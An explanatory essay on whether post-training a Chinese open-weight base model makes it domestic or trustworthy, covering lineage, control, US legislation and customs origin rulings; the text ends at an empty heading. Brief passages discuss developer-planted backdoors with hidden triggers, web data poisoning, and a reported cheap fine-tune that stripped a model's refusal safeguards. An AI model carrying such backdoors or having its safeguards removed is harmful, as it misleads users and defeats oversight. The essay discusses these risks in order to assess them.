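# When does fine-tuning a foreign base model change its origin and trustworthiness?

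## Base models, post-training and three meanings of origin

Many companies that sell an AI model did not train it from scratch. They download an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download, run and train further), add their own training, and release the result under a new name. Since the summer of 2025, the downloaded model has most often come from China. This raises two questions: whether the added training makes the model a domestic product, and whether it removes anything harmful that the first developer may have put in. People tend to confuse these questions because they use the word "origin" for both.

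### What crosses the border

A language model consists of a design, which fixes a sequence of calculations, and weights, the numbers used in those calculations. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that might come next.

Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, runs text through the model, compares the predicted next token with the real one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold grammar, facts, programming skill and habits of tone, all mixed together, and nobody can look at a single weight and say what it is for. An importer downloads these weights as a file, which is 64 gigabytes for a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each.

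Developers call the first large training run pretraining. Post-training is all the training that comes after it. The original developer usually does some post-training itself, so that the model follows instructions instead of merely continuing text, and the importer then does more. The base model is whatever model the later developer starts from, so a base model may already have gone through a good deal of post-training abroad. (Engineers sometimes keep the term for models fresh from pretraining.)

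### What an importer does to a base model

Adapter fine-tuning, the method that takes the least compute, freezes the downloaded weights and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them. Most of a model's weights are in large grids called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, the most common kind of adapter, LoRA, consists of two thin matrices, B (d rows and r columns) and A (r rows and d columns). The model then computes with W + BA in place of W. If d is 5,000 and r is 16, W holds 25 million numbers and the adapter holds 160,000, or 0.64% as many. The developer can ship the adapter as a separate file, which is useless without the base model, or add BA to W once and ship a single set of weights that looks like any other model.

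Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. The developer collects prompts and the answers it wants, then trains the model on them much as in pretraining, but with far less text.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. The base model therefore generates most of its own training material at this stage, and its existing abilities limit which behaviours training can reinforce. Continued pretraining uses the same method as the original pretraining, with large amounts of general text, sometimes trillions of tokens.

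In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers to a great many prompts. Only text passes from teacher to student, so the student's initial weights must come from another source, typically an existing model. For example, DeepSeek fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on the outputs of its own, larger DeepSeek-R1, and NVIDIA, the American chip company, hosts the resulting model. A developer can also start the student from random weights, but this costs much more.

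### Three American releases on Chinese bases

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a programming model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming a foreign base. A developer then noticed an internal identifier for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in responses from Cursor's servers. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger acknowledged the omission. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had accessed the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

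Cursor's own documents now name Kimi K2.5 as the base of Composer 2, including Rush's short post *A technical report on Composer 2* and the Cursor Research Team's full *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion weights for any one token. Cursor continued its pretraining on mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning in simulated editing sessions, updating all the weights. The successor, Composer 2.5, starts from the same Kimi weights. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85% of Composer 2.5's compute went into the additional training. A Cursor vice president had put the share for Composer 2 at roughly three quarters.

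NVIDIA disclosed the origin of its April 2025 release from the start. The *OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B* model card describes the model as a derivative of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained. NVIDIA trained it on 736,000 samples pairing competitive programming questions with answers from DeepSeek-R1. The starting weights therefore came from one Chinese company and the answers used for training from another. A related family, described in NVIDIA's *OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B* card, also starts from Qwen2.5. NVIDIA also uses the Nemotron name for models it built itself, so the name doesn't identify the base model.

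Perplexity, an American AI search company, post-trained the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship, and published the result as *R1 1776*. It tested the model on over a thousand examples covering sensitive topics in several languages, with human annotators and language models judging whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. It also reports that mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with the original's. Other developers have since made eleven fine-tunes of R1 1776, so these models have an American base that was itself built from a Chinese one.

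### How common the practice is

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, gives the best public view of which base models people build on. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent language models there. It counted a new upload as a derivative if the uploader had tagged one of those models as its parent and the upload had more than five downloads. It excluded copies merely repackaged for home computers. Chinese base models accounted for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026, when Alibaba's Qwen family alone accounted for 69% of all new derivatives.

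The number of Qwen derivatives has kept growing. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer report, reports 151,448, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. By the end of November, Hugging Face hosted more than 170,000 among over three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on the report's autumn edition.

Raw counts overstate the trend, since most uploads are rarely downloaded. In the summer report, 85.6% of all models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. That figure comes from a Chinese financial news article, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The article also reports, more informatively, that most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights that appeared between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. Only some of these adaptations involve post-training,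 because the term covers fine-tunes as well as format conversions, versions fitted to particular chips, and quantised copies, which hold the same weights at lower precision.

Researchers also often use Chinese open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) covers scientific papers on language models. Of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that use.

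Business use is much harder to see. Composer 2.5 is missing from every public tally of derivatives because Cursor offers it only inside its own product. Chan and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Meet the American techies who don't care where 'good enough' AI models come from* that Coinbase and other American companies were switching to Chinese models to save money. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party studied the subject for seven months in 2026, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. They concluded that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can adapt a model, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

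### Legal origin, lineage and control

Counting models by country requires a rule for assigning each model to a country, and researchers have chosen different rules. Lambert and Brand use the headquarters of the organisation that released the model, which they call an imperfect proxy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), a study of 1,981 American and Chinese models, assigns a community-made derivative to the country of its base family wherever the descent is clear. NVIDIA's coding model is American by headquarters but Chinese by descent. Neither rule is wrong, but "this model is of Chinese origin" is close to meaningless until the speaker picks one. Origin also has a third, legal meaning.

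Legal origin is the country that officials assign to a product so that they can apply a duty, a label or a purchasing rule. When several countries contributed to a product, officials applying trade law commonly use the substantial transformation test, which is whether processing produced a new article with a distinct name, character or use. Legal origin is decided for a particular purpose, so it may differ between statutes, and a legislature can change it even if the model's weights stay the same.

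A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models from which its weights descend. Further training can add to this lineage but cannot remove earlier models from it, so Composer 2.5 descends from Kimi K2.5 whether Cursor's share of the compute is 85% or 5%. A company can choose not to disclose a model's lineage, but comparing the weights of two models, such as a Nemotron model and a Qwen model, may reveal it.

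Control means who can now change the weights, switch the model off, read what users type into it, or set the terms of use. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own servers holds most of these powers, and the first developer has no access to the machine, whereas a customer who sends requests to the first developer's online service holds almost none. Control can also change without changing lineage. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product has since become Grok Build. Composer 2.5 therefore has a new owner, but its weights still derive from Moonshot's. (Cursor and SpaceX's AI arm are training a larger model from scratch, which would not derive from Moonshot's weights.) Downloading a model does not always give the user full control. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner note that some newer Chinese licences require large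 commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

None of the three meanings of origin establishes whether a buyer can trust the model, that is, expect it to do what its user needs, even on inputs nobody thought to test. An official can declare a model domestic without ever running it. Lineage shows who had the opportunity to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. That opportunity is a reason to inspect the model, but it is not evidence of a backdoor, and a model with a purely American lineage could also carry one, for example if a stranger put poisoned text on the web before the training run. Control prevents the first developer from altering the model after the download, but the download includes whatever was already in the weights.

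Trusting a model requires evidence about its behaviour. Perplexity's thousand or so test examples provide evidence about one behaviour that the company knew to look for, but not about whether R1 1776 writes safe code.

### Four worked cases

Real releases differ in too many ways to compare cleanly, so invented examples are useful here. Suppose a foreign company has trained a model with 32 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. The model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights to process every token. Four domestic developers each make a product from it, keep the finished weights on their own servers in their home country, and sell the model under their own names.

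| Case | What the domestic developer does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trains an adapter on 100 million tokens | The foreign weights, unchanged, plus a small add-on |
| B | Runs reinforcement learning for coding, using 5×10²³ operations | The foreign weights, all open to adjustment |
| C | Continues pretraining on 6 trillion tokens | The foreign weights, all open to adjustment, after 40% as much text again |
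| D | Trains new weights from random numbers on the foreign model's outputs | Weights with no foreign ancestor |

The amounts of additional training differ widely. Developer A uses one token for every 150,000 in the original training. Case B is measured in operations, the single additions and multiplications a computer performs, because token counts are a poor measure of effort in reinforcement learning. By the usual estimate, the original training took about 2.9×10²⁴ operations, and B adds roughly a sixth of that. Composer 2 combines B and C on a much larger base model.

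Control is the same in all four cases. A, B and C share a lineage, regardless of how much work their developers did. Their legal origin is debatable, and the case that it has changed gets stronger the more work the developers did.

Case D is hard to classify because the model's weights don't descend from a foreign model, but a foreign model wrote the text that shaped them. A rule that counts outputs as ancestry would also apply to Chinese models trained on American outputs. In July 2026, Chan and O'Brien reported that the Trump administration had accused Moonshot of covertly using Anthropic's Fable to build its newer model, Kimi K3. Beijing rejects accusations of illicit distillation as groundless. If this accusation is true, the rule would make Kimi K3 partly American.

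## The view that a model keeps the origin of its base weights

Under the simplest rule, a model made from Chinese weights stays Chinese, however much training an American company adds. Cases A, B and C would then all be foreign, as would Composer 2.5 and R1 1776. The best-known supporters of this view are in the US Congress and are more concerned about security than trade.

### Why origin might stay with the weights

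Adapters make the view easy to accept. Suppose a company runs a foreign model with a separate adapter file. The original weights are unchanged, so the company is plainly running the foreign model. If it then adds the adapter's numbers to the weights and ships a single file, the model gives the same outputs as before, apart from rounding. It would be strange if merging the files made the model domestic. Full fine-tuning also amounts to adding a number, usually a small one, to each weight, and continued pretraining does the same for longer. The company never discards the foreign weights and starts again in any of these cases.

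The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party give more practical reasons in *Beijing's AI Playbook*, their joint report of 20 November 2026. They argue that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing. Other companies can pass the model on under new names, so it may be inside many products by the time anyone decides it is a problem, and replacing it may take months.

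This gives a buyer who cares only about security a reason to ask about lineage. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by inspecting its weights, so the identity of the first developer is one of the few relevant facts a buyer could learn before running tests. A lineage rule is also easy to apply, since officials need to know only which weights a developer started from. A rule with a threshold, say a fifth of the original compute, would require someone to audit how much compute the developer used. It would also reward companies for training longer, even if the extra training did nothing useful.

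The argument depends on the first developer's training surviving later training, and the committees' own evidence on that is mixed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a news article on the report, they describe how an estimated $4,400 was enough to strip the safeguards from the newest open-weight model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer. The model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The committees rightly present this as a danger, but it also means that a later developer can cheaply undo some of the first developer's training. A backdoor is harder to remove on purpose because only the person who planted it knows the trigger, and only experiments can show whether ordinary fine-tuning removes one anyway.

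### What the committees found at three companies

The committees began their investigation in April 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announced the results, the committees asked about the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and how companies acquire the models.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and a fine-tuned model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Officials find the use of Chinese models hard to track because a free download leaves no invoice or contract. Cursor's customers also had no record that Composer 2 was built on Kimi.

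DoorDash gave the committees the best evidence on how hard it would be to remove Chinese models, and the burden it described is much smaller than the one they warn about. It had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. Replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could switch models for most of its other uses almost immediately.

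The committees base their warning on a comparison with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telecoms equipment. Another House committee called the equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committees draw the same lesson from DJI, whose cheap drones had become standard among American police departments, farmers and power companies by the time the government restricted new foreign-made models in December 2025.

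The comparison works better for tracing than for removal. The committees are right that a model is harder to find than a radio, because a radio is bolted to a particular tower while a model can have any number of copies under different names. But a company that has found a model can replace it without sending a crew up a tower. How long this takes depends on how much the company has built around the model and whether a good substitute exists. The committees have a stronger point about substitutes. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The two chairmen acknowledged in a July letter, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that Chinese models can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more room for customisation.

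The report makes twelve recommendations. One group, under the heading "Know What Is Running", includes a standard for recording where models come from and an AI bill of materials, which would list the base models, data, teacher models and tools that went into a product. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also lists a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would cover federal systems and include a narrow waiver process. The committees also want the government to help build American alternatives. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, this would include giving American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing resources.

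The proposed bar depends on the proposed records, because an agency that buys a renamed derivative can't tell that it is breaking the rule unless someone has recorded the base model. The bar also needs to define "Chinese-developed", which could mean that a Chinese company released the model or that a Chinese company trained its original weights, an ambiguity already present in a law Congress has passed.

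### Section 1532 and the words "developed by"

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws) became law in December 2025. It gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek. It also includes AI developed by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%.

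The section doesn't name Alibaba or Moonshot, but their models, Qwen and Kimi, could come under a separate provision. It requires the Secretary to consider issuing guidance to exclude AI from a wider set of companies where it poses a risk to national security. These include AI companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, companies on certain US government lists, and companies under unmitigated ownership, control or influence by one of those four countries. The provision has no effect on Qwen or Kimi unless the Secretary issues the guidance.

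The text doesn't mention derivatives, so it is unclear whether the ban covers R1 1776, which Perplexity made by post-training DeepSeek-R1. A contractor could argue that Perplexity developed R1 1776 because it trained, tested and released the model. The definition also includes successors, but "developed by" applies to them too, so "successor" most naturally means DeepSeek's own later versions. A government lawyer could reply that most of the work in R1 1776 is still DeepSeek's, and that anyone who runs it is using AI that DeepSeek developed. This reply would be strongest against a contractor that keeps its adapter in a separate file, because DeepSeek's own weights would then be on the contractor's server.

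The contractor may have the stronger argument, because Congress has used broader wording before. Section 889 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, which dealt with Huawei and ZTE, covers any system that uses their equipment as a substantial or essential component. Similar wording in section 1532 would easily have covered R1 1776. Without it, the section clearly covers DeepSeek's own weights but only arguably covers an American derivative.

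Section 1532 also departs from lineage when a Chinese developer fine-tunes an American model. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama, an American open-weight model, on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The section covers this model because DeepSeek developed it, but the model is American if origin stays with the base weights. Few people in Congress would accept that result for a defence system. They seem to want a rule under which any Chinese training counts, whether it came first or last. Such a rule concerns exposure to Chinese developers more than origin.

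Contractors may not use covered AI in performing a contract with the department, but section 1532 doesn't require them to make any checks, such as asking suppliers about base models or comparing weights, or to certify the result. The purchasing rules under section 889, by contrast, require a company to make a reasonable inquiry before it declares whether it uses the banned equipment. A contractor that buys a coding tool with an undisclosed DeepSeek base could break section 1532 without knowing it, and a careful one will question its suppliers anyway.

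The Secretary can waive the ban case by case on four grounds:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence and other operational military activities
- mission-critical functions

The last ground is broad, though the Secretary must also take whatever steps seem necessary to reduce the risk. None of the four grounds depends on how much an American company has retrained the model or how well the model did in tests. Such evidence could persuade a Secretary to use the power, but it doesn't take a model outside the ban.

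### The DeepSeek order and the bills in Congress

The Department of Homeland Security used wider language for civilian agencies. Its order, dated 24 July 2026 and published that October, requires them to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their IT systems. The order also applies to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), and R1 1776 clearly fits that description.

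NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning-Nemotron-32B may also fit the order's wording, since training a Qwen model on DeepSeek-R1's answers could fairly be called developing a product using DeepSeek. The order would then cover a model that contains none of DeepSeek's weights. This reading would also count against case D, whose developer trained new weights on a foreign model's outputs.

The order rests on a 2018 law about supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order excludes national security systems. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports.

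The No Adversarial AI Act would ban all foreign adversary AI models from federal IT systems, not just one developer's, according to its sponsor John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). It was still a bill when he made that statement on 19 October 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Like section 1532, his description doesn't make clear whether derivatives are covered. A model that an American company built from Qwen is a foreign adversary's model only if origin stays with the weights. Congress could also settle the point in its next annual defence bill, which it was still working on in early December, as section 1532 became law through the previous one.

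Other proposals rely on publicity instead of bans. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In November, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models, which would discourage their use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A disclosure rule would need to cover derivatives to be of much use, because Cursor's customers would otherwise learn only that they were using Composer 2, an American product.

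### How a licence ties a derivative to its base

A licence can give the first developer continuing legal rights over models that other companies build from its weights. Even when the weights are free to download, the licence terms usually apply to modified versions as well as exact copies. Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, but they still had to follow the licence of each model they used.

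Some of these licences impose few conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and sell the model if they keep the copyright notice. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, the predecessor of Cursor's base model, requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K2", even if it runs on a derivative. Alibaba's licence for Qwen2.5-72B requires a company with more than 100 million monthly users to request a separate licence, and it sends disputes to the courts in Hangzhou.

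The House committees expect the terms for using Chinese models to get tougher. They argue that Chinese developers, with state support, have offered models at prices American developers struggle to match, and are now starting to make money from the dependence this created. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

A company that already has the weights can usually keep using them on the terms it accepted, so the first developer's main leverage is over the next version. An American company that has built its training data, tests and serving software around Qwen will want Qwen's successor, which may come with a worse licence or may not be available. Post-training doesn't remove this dependence and may increase it, because the company would have more work to redo if it switched to another base.

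Licences are nonetheless weak evidence of national origin. Meta's Llama licence also places conditions on very large companies and on the names of derivatives, but people don't generally consider a Chinese company's fine-tune of Llama American. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled. If it doesn't, a licence binds only as a contract, and a company that got the weights from someone else without agreeing to the terms may not be bound by them.

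### Where a lineage rule would stop

A rule that assigns origin by base weights has no natural stopping point, because it applies to each new generation of models. Every fine-tune of R1 1776 would be Chinese, and so would any model later built from one of those fine-tunes. Developers also merge models by averaging their weights, so a model could be one-tenth Qwen. If training on outputs counts as well, as the DeepSeek order may imply, the rule would also cover models that share no weights with a Chinese one. Chinese bases already account for most new derivatives on Hugging Face. After several more generations, the label might apply to so many models that a buyer could learn little from it about any one of them.

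Supporters can reply that other laws also trace an input into later products. The US ban on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang applies to a shirt sewn in Vietnam if the cotton came from Xinjiang, and it sets no minimum share. Congress could also choose a stopping point, such as section 889's "substantial or essential component" test or a limit of one generation of derivatives. Any such line would be somewhat arbitrary, as most legal thresholds are. The committees also want to apply their bar only to federal work and to high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, so it would never cover most derivatives.

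This reply makes the rule workable but gives up part of the original claim. If the government keeps a Qwen derivative out of a power grid's control room but lets Airbnb use the same model for customer support, the model's origin is the same in both places. The two uses differ in how much harm a hidden fault could do, and lineage is only a reason for caution.

Undisclosed descent is the harder problem. The public learned about Composer 2's base because of a stray identifier, which a more careful company would not have left. If the company also keeps the weights on its own servers, outsiders cannot compare them with Kimi's. A duty to declare the base model would help, because a contractor that lied to the government would risk penalties for fraud and its own employees might expose it. But some sellers don't know the base model themselves, because they fine-tuned a model that had already been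 renamed and can pass on only what their supplier disclosed. The government would then enforce the rule mainly against companies like NVIDIA, which publish their base models, unless its buyers also refused any model whose seller could not document its lineage.

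## The view that enough domestic work makes a domestic product

Under a lineage rule, no amount of American training makes a Chinese model American, but trade law treats most other goods differently. US officials regard a product made with foreign materials as American once someone in the United States has turned those materials into something new. Since 2013 they have applied this reasoning to software that programmers in China, Malaysia and India helped to write. If it also applies to models, cases B and C, and perhaps even case A, could legally be domestic products despite their foreign lineage.

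### What the test requires

Section 2518(4)(B) of title 19 of the U.S. Code (2018) gives two ways for an article to qualify as the product of a country. The article can be wholly the growth, product or manufacture of that country. If it contains materials from elsewhere, they must be substantially transformed there into a "new and different article of commerce" with a different name, character or use. A model built on foreign weights can qualify only in the second way.

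The formula is much older than the statute and comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anheuser-Busch Brewing Ass'n v. United States* (1908). The brewer had imported hand-cut corks from Spain, used them to bottle beer for export, and claimed back $27,000 in duty. Only companies that exported articles manufactured in the United States from imported materials could get the refund. Anheuser-Busch argued that it had manufactured the corks. Its workers sorted and branded them, blew out the dust and worms, washed and steamed them, and sealed the pores with a secret bath of glycerin and alcohol. The treatment took up to three days, and beer bottled with untreated corks would have spoiled.

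The Court refused the refund. It reasoned that changing an article is not enough to count as manufacture. A new article must emerge with a distinctive name, character or use, and a cork that has been through the brewer's process "is still a cork". An opponent of the view that enough domestic work makes a domestic product could similarly argue that a fine-tuned language model is still the base model.

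In 1940 an appeals court applied the formula to labelling, in a case about wooden blocks from Japan. An American company drilled holes in the blocks and filled the holes with bristles to make hairbrushes and toothbrushes. The court held that the brushes didn't need a "Japan" label, because the blocks had become part of a new article. In *Substantial Transformation*, a history of the test, the trade lawyer Peterson uses the brushes to show that the test sets no minimum amount of work. Drilling and filling holes was enough, while three days of partly skilled treatment did not make the corks a new article. When Congress wants a minimum, it writes one into the law, as it did in a tariff programme for developing countries that requires 35% of a product's value to come from the exporting country.

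### What the government may buy, and who decides

The Trade Agreements Act of 1979 applies the test to US government purchases. For most purchases above a set value, agencies can buy only products of the United States or a designated country. Designated countries include those with a US procurement or free-trade agreement, along with some developing and Caribbean countries. In 2014, the threshold was $204,000 and neither China nor India was designated, according to The Government Contractor's *Country Of Origin Requirements For Intangible Software* (2014). An American origin would therefore make a Qwen derivative much easier to sell to an agency. It wouldn't lift the section 1532 ban on DeepSeek, because that ban depends on who developed the AI.

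U.S. Customs and Border Protection (Customs) applies the test. A company that wants a ruling writes to the agency's headquarters in Washington, describes its product and names the country it claims as the origin. According to the online federal regulations (eCFR), Customs can respond with an advisory ruling, which is a non-binding statement of the general law, or a final determination, which applies the law to the particular product. Customs must publish notice of a final determination within 60 days, and the Court of International Trade can review the determination.

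The two companies that received software rulings in 2025 each waited about six months. Philips waited fifteen months for U.S. Customs and Border Protection's ruling, *Country of Origin of Ultrasound System 5100 POC Series* (2026), issued this July. Officials rely largely on what the company tells them, but the U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* applies a federal criminal law on false statements to anyone who lies about origin to get around the purchasing limits.

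An American manufacturer of a "like product" may also request a ruling, ask Customs to reconsider one or challenge one in court, as may unions and trade associations in the same industry. If Customs ruled that a Qwen derivative was American, a US company that trains its own models from scratch could contest the decision.

### How programming made a foreign chip American

The most useful precedent for models is *Data General Corp v. United States* (1982), in which the Court of International Trade considered programmable read-only memory chips, or PROMs. A new PROM has a grid of connections but stores no information. An American company had made the silicon wafers, and a plant abroad had cut them into chips and sealed each one in a package. Both sides agreed that this work abroad made the chips foreign. Data General then programmed the chips in the United States by breaking or fusing some of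 their tiny connections. It sent them abroad again for assembly into circuit boards, and it would owe less duty on the boards if the programmed chips counted as American parts.

The government's lawyers based their argument on the amount of work. Making a chip took 11 or 13 steps and about 320 hours, while programming one was a single brief operation. The court was not persuaded, partly because the 320 hours included making the wafers, which had happened in the United States. It also thought the government had underestimated the programming. Copying a pattern from a master chip was quick, but an experienced engineer first had to design the pattern and produce the master.

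The court found changes in name, character and use, and added that any one of them would have been enough. A PROM can in practice be programmed only once, so a programmed one is no longer "programmable" and no longer a PROM. Programming also altered the connections inside the chip, which the court considered its essence. The change was invisible, but electronic testing could detect it. The chip could not be used as a memory until Data General had programmed it. The judge said that courts should interpret customs law with enough "elasticity" to keep up with advances in electronics.

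*Data General* was a dispute about import duty, and Peterson cites a warning in a later decision that the test can't work in exactly the same way under every statute. Customs still relies on the case when it decides what the government may buy, including software that involves no chip.

### Source code from abroad, software from America

Programmers write source code, which people can read but a computer can't run directly. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, the ones and zeros that a computer can execute. A software build consists of this conversion, joining the parts of the program together, and fixing whatever goes wrong.

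Customs first considered software sold only as a download in 2012, when Talend asked about two products. Talend designed the first, its database software, in France. Programmers in China wrote the source code, a team in France did the build, which was about 20% of the work, and testers in China checked the result. Customs placed the origin in France because the main design work and the build had happened there. For the second product, which Talend built in France or Germany, the place of the build was enough to decide the origin.

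The Talend ruling was only advisory, and lawyers disagreed about its reasoning. Murphy and Spuhler (2013), in *CBP Issues Guidance on Country of Origin*, read it as an application of *Data General*, a case about programming a chip, and took the build to be the step that changed the program's character. The Government Contractor objected that Customs had discussed *Data General* without explaining how it related to intangible software or why the build mattered so much.

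Customs gave a fuller explanation the next year in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Trade Agreements Act; Substantial Transformation; Country of Origin of Software* (2013). AvePoint, an American company, sold DocAve, a set of tools for managing Microsoft SharePoint sites. Its staff in China put in 80% of the hours spent writing source code. They wrote modules that could not run independently. Only the American team had access to the whole source code. It compiled the modules, rewrote code where they conflicted and made the installation package. Customs compared this with programming the PROM and found that the build had turned the modules into a new article, DocAve. It also noted that 68% of all development hours, including 90% of the research, were American. AvePoint had submitted no documents to support these percentages, and Customs presumed they were correct.

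U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning Certain Data Protection Software Products* (2016) made it hard to sustain the natural reading of the DocAve ruling as a reward for doing most of the work in the United States. e-Lock, a Malaysian security company, wrote the source code for four products in Malaysia. Its engineers then compiled and tested the software in the United States and loaded it onto American discs. e-Lock gave Customs figures for the cost and time of the work in each country, but Customs didn't weigh them in its analysis. It found the build alone "sufficient", reasoning that the name changed from source code to object code, the character from computer code to finished software, and the use from instructions to an executable program.

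U.S. Customs and Border Protection relied on the same point in *Country of Origin of Unifyia Platform Software* (2025), about software that checks the identities of people logging in to US government systems. A team in India wrote 80% of the source code. Unifyia's American staff designed the software and cleaned and debugged the Indian code. Customs could have cited this work as the transformation, but it instead cited the next step, in which an American server or online platform automatically compiles the code. This step needs almost no human labour, yet it was enough to change the software's legal origin.

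CIS Secure's product most resembles a fine-tuned model. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning; Software Products* (2019), the company downloaded the open-source code of the phone operating system Android, deleted and modified parts of it, and added its own code to make phones more secure. Developers in Virginia and Canada wrote the changes, and a server in Virginia compiled the modified software, sometimes overnight. Customs ruled that the company had substantially transformed the software in the United States. It didn't consider where Android's own code came from, though the original code normally makes up most of a modified operating system. Customs based its ruling on the compiling rather than the modifications, so the ruling doesn't establish that modifying someone else's open-source product is enough to make it domestic.

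Who wrote the source code didn't decide any of these cases because Customs treated the code as a material, much as the 1940 court treated the wooden blocks. The Indian code still determined how Unifyia's program behaved after compilation, but under the test, a product's origin is the last place where someone made a new article, regardless of who contributed most to the finished one.

### What the 2025 rulings left open

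AvePoint returned to Customs in 2025 with a different product, a tool for moving documents into Microsoft's systems. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Notice of Issuance of Final Determination Concerning FLY Server* (2025) gives the same breakdown of hours as for DocAve, including the share of coding in China. This time Customs listed the hours among the facts but did not use them in its reasoning, and it relied on the earlier build rulings without mentioning *Data General*.

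In 2013 Customs had called DocAve a product of the United States, but for FLY Server and Unifyia it held only that the last substantial transformation took place there. It told both companies to ask the purchasing agency whether their software was a "U.S.-made end product", the category that the purchasing rules use, and to read a 2020 appeals-court decision, *Acetris Health v. United States*.

*Acetris* was about pills that a company made in New Jersey from an active ingredient made in India. Customs had called the pills Indian because pressing an ingredient into a tablet didn't transform it. The appeals court held that purchasing agencies don't have to follow Customs on this, and it read the purchasing rules more broadly. Under its reading, an article qualifies if a company either manufactured it in the United States or substantially transformed it there. The pills met the first condition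 even though their main ingredient was foreign.

Under *Acetris*, an agency could reject a developer's post-trained model despite a favourable ruling from Customs. But a developer whose training failed the transformation test could also use the case to argue that it had produced or manufactured the model in the United States, because post-training is how such a model is made and the developer did it there.

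### The case for a post-trained model

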